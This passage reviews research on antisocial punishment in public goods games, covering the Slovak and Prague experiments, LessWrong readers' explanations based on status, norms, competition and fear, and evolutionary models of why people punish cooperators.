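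The Slovak evidence comes from *Anti-Social Behavior in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2018), a study of 2,309 adolescents, 630 of them in eastern Slovakia and the rest in rural Uganda. In the study's game, two players receive the same sum and simultaneously decide whether to pay 10% of it to destroy half of the other's. Neither can gain money by destroying. Among adolescents deciding alone, 32% in Slovakia and 53% in Uganda chose to destroy. The Slovak figure is high, but earlier studies found rates of 8 to 40% among Dutch students and 10 to 26% among Ukrainian students. The game also has no cooperators or free-riders, so it cannot show whether Slovaks resent people who contribute.

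The same team later tested 795 university students in eastern Slovakia and reported the results in *Nastiness in Groups* (2024). As in the earlier study, participants decided once without knowing the other player's choice, and also said how they would respond to each possible choice. Only 4% of those deciding alone would destroy the money of someone who had left theirs intact. The average over all three decisions was 20%, so the other two, in which the partner had destroyed their money or might have, must have averaged about 28%. The students were thus much more willing to do harm when they had, or might have, something to avenge. This fits the revenge hypothesis better than it fits the picture of the man in the pub who throws dirt at anyone trying to help. Bauer and colleagues also warn against taking high rates in the standard game at face value, because players there can only do harm.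 They saw less destruction in a version that also let players be kind.

### Sustrik's later verdict

In his contribution to the LessWrong Review, Sustrik wrote that he was not entirely happy with his explanation, because it came only from introspection and lacked "sound game-theoretic backing". Game theory could give some support to the revenge part. If nobody punishes, a lone free-rider earns 12 tokens more per round than by contributing everything. If spending a few tokens on retaliation made the others stop punishing, the free-rider would soon earn them back. But this works only while the others keep contributing, and they have little reason to if contributing gets them punished. The Stakhanovite argument is harder to support with game theory, since the person who throws the punch gains nothing from it.

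Sustrik also passed on an idea he had read somewhere but could no longer trace. Putting $100 into a common pool matters little to someone well off but may be a serious threat to someone who is barely getting by, so the rich will cooperate more readily than the poor. If people describe cooperators as good and everyone else as bad, the poor may see the arrangement as a scam that lets the rich buy moral superiority, and may punish cooperators to retaliate against it.

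This may well describe some real disputes over charity or public campaigns, but it explains little about the 2008 experiment. The researchers gave every player the same 20 tokens in each round, and anyone who contributed 10 lost 6 after receiving their return from the pool. Most of the students also came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families. A token might still have meant more to a poorer student, but the players were anonymous and could not tell whether a generous contributor was rich. To test the idea, researchers would have to give players different numbers of tokens and let everyone see who had more.

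## Other explanations, and the experiments that test them

Cooperators can seem to be claiming moral superiority even when nobody is rich or poor. Some of Sustrik's readers thought generous people provoke resentment by making others look bad. Others thought a generous person threatens to raise the standard everyone has to meet. Some researchers doubt that hostility to cooperation is the main motive and suggest rivalry or fear instead.

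### Cutting the giver down

One LessWrong reader, speaking from experience, summed up the attitude as "Who does he think he is?" On this account, contributing to a common cause raises the giver's standing because it shows he has resources to spare. In some societies, people doubt that anyone gives except to gain status, so they try to lower the giver's standing. Researchers call this do-gooder derogation.

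Another reader asked whether the explanation needed the suspicion, since a rival's rise in status is unwelcome whatever the rival intended. The first reader replied that punishers accuse givers of bad motives openly and indignantly. Someone else suggested that wanting to hold another person back is embarrassing to admit, so people accuse the giver of manipulation instead, and may sincerely believe it. If so, asking punishers about their motives will not show which explanation is right.

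The first reader had also mentioned tall poppy syndrome, the habit of cutting down people who stand out, which Australians often say they have. An objector pointed out that students in Melbourne punished free-riders more than students anywhere else did, and punished cooperators less than students anywhere except Boston. The first reader denied making any prediction about the game. Another participant in the discussion noted that the study cannot show whether people punished cooperators because they resented them or because they suspected them of handing out fines. The objector answered that this hardly matters for Melbourne, where students rarely punished cooperators for any reason.

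The objector was right about Melbourne, but the result is only weak evidence against the status explanation. Tall poppies are usually prominent people, whereas the players were anonymous, and contributing 20 tokens could not improve anyone's reputation outside the session. A better test would let players benefit from a reputation for generosity.

Aleta Pleasant and Pat Barclay ran such a test, reported in *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (2018). The Association for Psychological Science describes the design in *"You're Making Us Look Bad!" Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished*. Groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game in which the experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally. After each round, players could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 from another player. Half the groups had an observer, who watched the contributions and chose one player as a partner for another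 game in which both could earn money. Players in these groups therefore had a reason to look more generous than the rest of their group.

Pleasant and Barclay report in The Conversation that the best cooperators were punished five times as much when players competed to be chosen by the observer. The punishment held back high contributors who were making others look bad. Contributions rose from round to round without an observer but not with one. According to the paper's abstract, the extra punishment of high contributors cannot be explained by differences in contributions, in the punishment of low contributors or in confusion about the rules.

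This is good evidence that competition for reputation can cause antisocial punishment. It is weaker evidence about the 2008 experiment, where nobody chose partners and a generous player gained nothing by standing out. Such competition would explain those results only if students brought the habit from places where reputation does matter.

### The threat of a higher standard

A reader from Eastern Europe admitted to the tendency Sustrik describes but gave a different reason for it. The reader said that most people around them free ride as much as they can, and that they do the same. They explained that they have negative feelings toward activists because they would have to cooperate too if activists made cooperation the new norm.

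When asked about people who do even less, the reader said they preferred a certain level of cooperation and disliked departures from it in either direction. The reader found other people who merely keep to themselves mildly reassuring. People who break laws or do harm made the reader angry, but less than activists did, perhaps because such behaviour seemed normal and less personally threatening.

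The economist Robin Hanson discussed similar experiments in his 2010 post "Looking Too Good". A reader who pointed to the post took from it the idea that extreme generosity can look like an attempt to set an undesirable standard. As a remedy, the post suggested that unusually productive people should under-report what they do and give others the credit.

In *Generosity Can Breed Contempt*, Kraft reports an experiment that fits this account. It gave 310 volunteers points that they could keep or contribute to a group, and their final totals determined their chances of winning a gift card. Each volunteer saw the contributions of five other members, all simulated by computer, and could then punish them. Volunteers ostracised both the least and the most generous members. This resembles the reader's dislike of departures in either direction, but it doesn't separate the norm explanation from the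 status one, because the most generous member both raises the standard and makes the others look bad.

The norm explanation accounts well for hostility to activists, whose success could take other people's time or money. It fits the payoffs of the 2008 game less well. If everyone contributed fully, a free-rider would earn 32 tokens, so he would lose from the higher standard only if the other three players were already giving more than ten tokens each on average. In Athens, Riyadh and Istanbul, average contributions with punishment were well below ten, so a typical free-rider there would have gained from the norm he was supposedly resisting.

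One reader replied that people act on habits that once helped them, without working out whether they still do. The same answer would be needed to explain why people punish cooperators in single-round games, where there are no later rounds in which a higher standard could cause trouble.

A reader who nominated the essay for the LessWrong Review put the idea more generally. Some norms accidentally produce a bad equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For example, universities ask for publications to encourage good research, and researchers respond by manipulating their statistics. The nominator thought antisocial punishment was more worrying because it mostly serves to keep existing norms in force, whatever they are.

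Punishing people who refuse to punish can have the same effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Players in the 2008 game couldn't target people for refusing to punish, because they never learned who had punished whom. Any pressure to keep contributions low had to come from fining contributors.

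Two readers proposed experiments that bear on this. In the first, experimenters would tell players that the others had contributed more in the first round than they really had, and see whether contributions then stayed at that false level. If they did, it would suggest that players in the cities where contributions stayed flat were keeping to the level they had started at. In the second, each of four players would get back only 20% of the pool, so the group would lose 0.2 tokens for every token contributed. If students in Boston still fined people for keeping their tokens, they would be defending a norm of contributing even when it hurt the group.

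### Wanting to finish ahead

A player may also punish cooperators to get ahead of them, without objecting to their cooperation. Punishment usually takes three tokens from the target for each token the punisher spends, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. If this is the motive, players should stop punishing cooperators once punishment costs them as much as it takes from the target.

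*Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) reviews experiments that varied the price of punishing, with mixed results. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that antisocial punishment disappeared among Swiss participants when punishers paid as much as they took away. Egas and Riedl tested Dutch speakers around the world and found that it made up 28% of all acts of punishment when punishers paid less than they took away, about 20% when they paid the same amount, and 13% when they paid three times as much. In that last case, punishers lost more than their targets did, so they cannot have been trying to get ahead of them.

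In *Punishment Without Crime*, Belianin (2013) tried to separate the motives more directly, with 320 students in Moscow, Perm and Tomsk. Groups of four played one round without punishment and then one with it, so no one could be avenging an earlier fine. To take one point from another player, a student gave up 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.5 in others.

In the cheap sessions, Belianin then made the players a surprise offer of insurance against being punished. They could pay for it with new money or with money they had just spent on punishing. Someone who had punished out of fear should be glad to move that money to insurance. Players also chose whether to destroy the fines they had imposed or pass the money to the other two group members. Someone who wanted to finish first should always destroy the fines, because passing them on would give money to rivals.

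| | Target gave less than punisher | Target gave more than punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Number of punishments | 187 | 78 |
| Average fine when punishing was cheap | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Average fine when punishing was expensive | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Median insurance bought | 1 | 5 |
| Fines passed to other players | 52% | 41% |
| Punishers who said they wanted to earn more than the target | 12% | 43% |

The price of a fine strongly affected how heavily students fined those who had given more, but barely affected how heavily they fined those who had given less. This pattern and the questionnaire answers both fit the idea that students were competing for relative position. But a purely competitive player would not have passed on any fines, and students did so in 41% of the cases where they had punished someone more generous. Fear seems to have mattered too, since these punishers bought so much insurance.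 But a competitive player also has reason to protect his own points, so the insurance doesn't clearly distinguish the two motives.

In the introduction, Belianin attributes about a third of the punishment of higher contributors to competition, but the share is 82% in the paper's statistical model. This makes it hard to say how common each motive was. There is stronger evidence that many students who fined a cooperator were thinking about their own position.

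### Fear of being punished first

Another experiment found more direct signs of fear. In *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, Cheung (2011) had 123 people in Sydney decide in advance how they would punish in every possible case. To keep the number of cases manageable, he used groups of three and let each player contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6 points, which left ten combinations of contributions by the other two players. Each participant decided how much to punish both of them in all ten, so Cheung could compare how the same person would treat a generous target and a mean one.

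Half the participants were willing to punish someone. When their target had given at least as much as they had, they punished slightly less the more the target had given. If they resented generosity, one would expect the opposite. Most of the 16 cities showed the same pattern.

Cheung also asked how much punishment participants expected to receive. Among those who contributed nothing, punishers expected 2.9 points on average and non-punishers expected 1. He suggests that these punishers were retaliating in advance, which would extend the revenge explanation to single-round games. But punishers in general expected more punishment than non-punishers, so some may have assumed that others would punish too.

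### Do punishers single out the most generous?

The Prague experiment by Kuběna and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They used groups of twelve because a player in a group of four can hardly distinguish a high contributor from an exceptional one. In eight of the ten groups, people in the top quarter of contributors received more punishment the more they gave. Punishment was lowest around the ninth-lowest contribution of the twelve. The 30 contributions far above the rest drew an average of 0.47 penalty marks, compared with 0.19 for others above the median. The researchers called this the Justine effect, after the Marquis de Sade's novel about a virtuous woman's misfortunes.

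The anti-social punishers were mostly low contributors, and 15 of the 25 players the researchers classed as malicious punished the top contributor at least once. They often fined other free-riders too, so they were not defending free-riders as a group. Punishing high contributors was also an inefficient way to get ahead. Each penalty mark took 10% of the target's earnings, and high contributors earned the least, so hurting them cost on average about one and a half times as much as hurting the lowest contributors. Kuběna and colleagues favour envy as the explanation, in a form where people most enjoy harming those least like themselves.

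The Prague and Sydney results are compatible if most punishers don't care who is most generous but a few do. In Cheung's groups of three, a contributor could hardly stand out from a crowd. Even in Prague, the effect was small compared with the punishment of low contributors, so it probably doesn't explain most of the antisocial punishment in the 2008 study.

Some of that punishment may not have been hostile. A player who gives 5 tokens and fines another who gave 5 may want both to give more. Sylwester and colleagues note that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not significantly reduce their contributions afterwards. But in Belianin's experiment, only 13 of 278 punishments were given to someone who had contributed the same amount as the punisher, so this motive cannot explain much of the punishment there.

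Christian Thöni, one of the 2008 researchers, has proposed another motive, unrelated to disliking cooperation. Suppose two players each contribute 10 tokens, and one then spends 4 to punish a free-rider while the other spends nothing. The punisher is now 4 tokens behind the other contributor and can catch up by spending 2 more to reduce that player's earnings by 6. This would count as antisocial punishment in the experiment, even though the punisher had set out to enforce cooperation and resented paying for it alone.

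### When punishing cooperators pays

These motives don't explain how such costly behaviour could survive. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, modelled a population in which successful strategies spread through inheritance or imitation, and new ones occasionally appear. Players can cooperate, defect (contribute nothing but share the pool), or opt out as "loners" for a fixed payment. This payment is more than players would earn in a group of defectors but less than they would earn in a group of cooperators.

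Without punishment, the population cycles among three types, because defectors exploit cooperators, loners do better than defectors, and cooperators do better than loners. Earlier models had added only cooperators who punish defectors, and this addition stops the cycle at cooperation. Rand and Nowak let everyone punish anyone. Players have three ways to play and can choose whether to punish each of the three types, so there are 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random sets of payoffs.

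| Punishment allowed | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only cooperators punishing defectors | 87% |
| Anyone punishing anyone | 34% |

Most of the punishment of cooperators came from loners. In a population of loners, a few cooperators who meet one another can earn more than the fixed payment, so their strategy would normally spread. Loners who punish them prevent this. While cooperators are rare, these loners give up little by punishing, because each seldom meets a cooperator, but each cooperator may face several punishers at once. The man in Sustrik's pub behaves rather like these loners, except that he would still enjoy any improvements to the village, whereas a loner gets no share of the pool.

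In the model, punishment protects whichever strategy is already established, much as the reader who nominated Sustrik's essay suspected. This undermines the claim that punishment evolved because it promotes cooperation. The results from Boston are consistent with the model, since Rand and Nowak expect punishment to fall mainly on defectors where cooperators are common.

Rand and Nowak also ran two online experiments. People who took the fixed payment when they could opt out contributed less when they had to play, and punished high contributors more. The model predicts this, though Rand and Nowak acknowledge that other explanations are possible. When nobody can opt out, as in the 2008 game, the model predicts that defectors who punish cooperators will always be the most common type, but they weren't in Boston or Copenhagen. Rand and Nowak infer that people bring habits to the laboratory that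 they formed in situations they could walk away from.

The results of other models depend on their assumptions. Julián García and Arne Traulsen found in 2012 that selection can favour cooperation again if defectors may punish cooperators but loners may not. Szolnoki and Perc (*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, 2017) left out loners and placed players on a grid where they interacted with their neighbours. Some defectors left the punishing of cooperators to other defectors, and this made the punishment of free-riders effective again. García and Traulsen (*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, 2019) later used a model that allowed every strategy. They found that coordinated punishment can emerge and support cooperation, but that coordinated antisocial punishment can undermine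 it.

*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) compares the loner who punishes contributors to a public that does nothing to defend democratic institutions and penalises those who do.

### Differences between people and between cities

Competition and fear, as Belianin and Cheung studied them, explain why one player punishes cooperators and another in the same room doesn't, but they don't by themselves explain why Muscat differs from Boston. Belianin found similar punishment in his three cities, which are thousands of kilometres apart but all in Russia. Fear of being fined for free riding should not vary much between the 16 cities, because the punishment of free-riders didn't. But where people often fine cooperators too, everyone has more reason to expect a fine, and a habit of fining others first might sustain itself.

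The status explanation predicts differences between cities only if people compete for status more fiercely in some places than in others. Sylwester and colleagues argue that they do, and that antisocial punishment can raise the punisher's status even while it makes the group poorer. Testing this would require measuring status competition independently of the game. The reader who proposed the status explanation suspected that religion matters because Protestant cultures tend to see altruism as a duty, while others see it as odd or insincere. Chengdu is an obvious exception, since it isn't Protestant and students there rarely punished cooperators.

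If the norm explanation is right, antisocial punishment should be more common where people are used to contributing little, because a generous player stands out more there. Athens fits this prediction, but students in Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk contributed more than those in Boston before punishment became possible.

Rand and Nowak's model predicts more punishment of cooperators where cooperators are rarer, which broadly matches the results of the punishment game in the 16 cities. But in the model, the punishment and the rarity of cooperators affect each other, so the match does not show which came first. Letting students opt out of the game for a fixed payment would be a sharper test. If the model is right, more students should take the payment in Athens than in Boston, and those who take it should be the ones most inclined to punish cooperators when they have to play.
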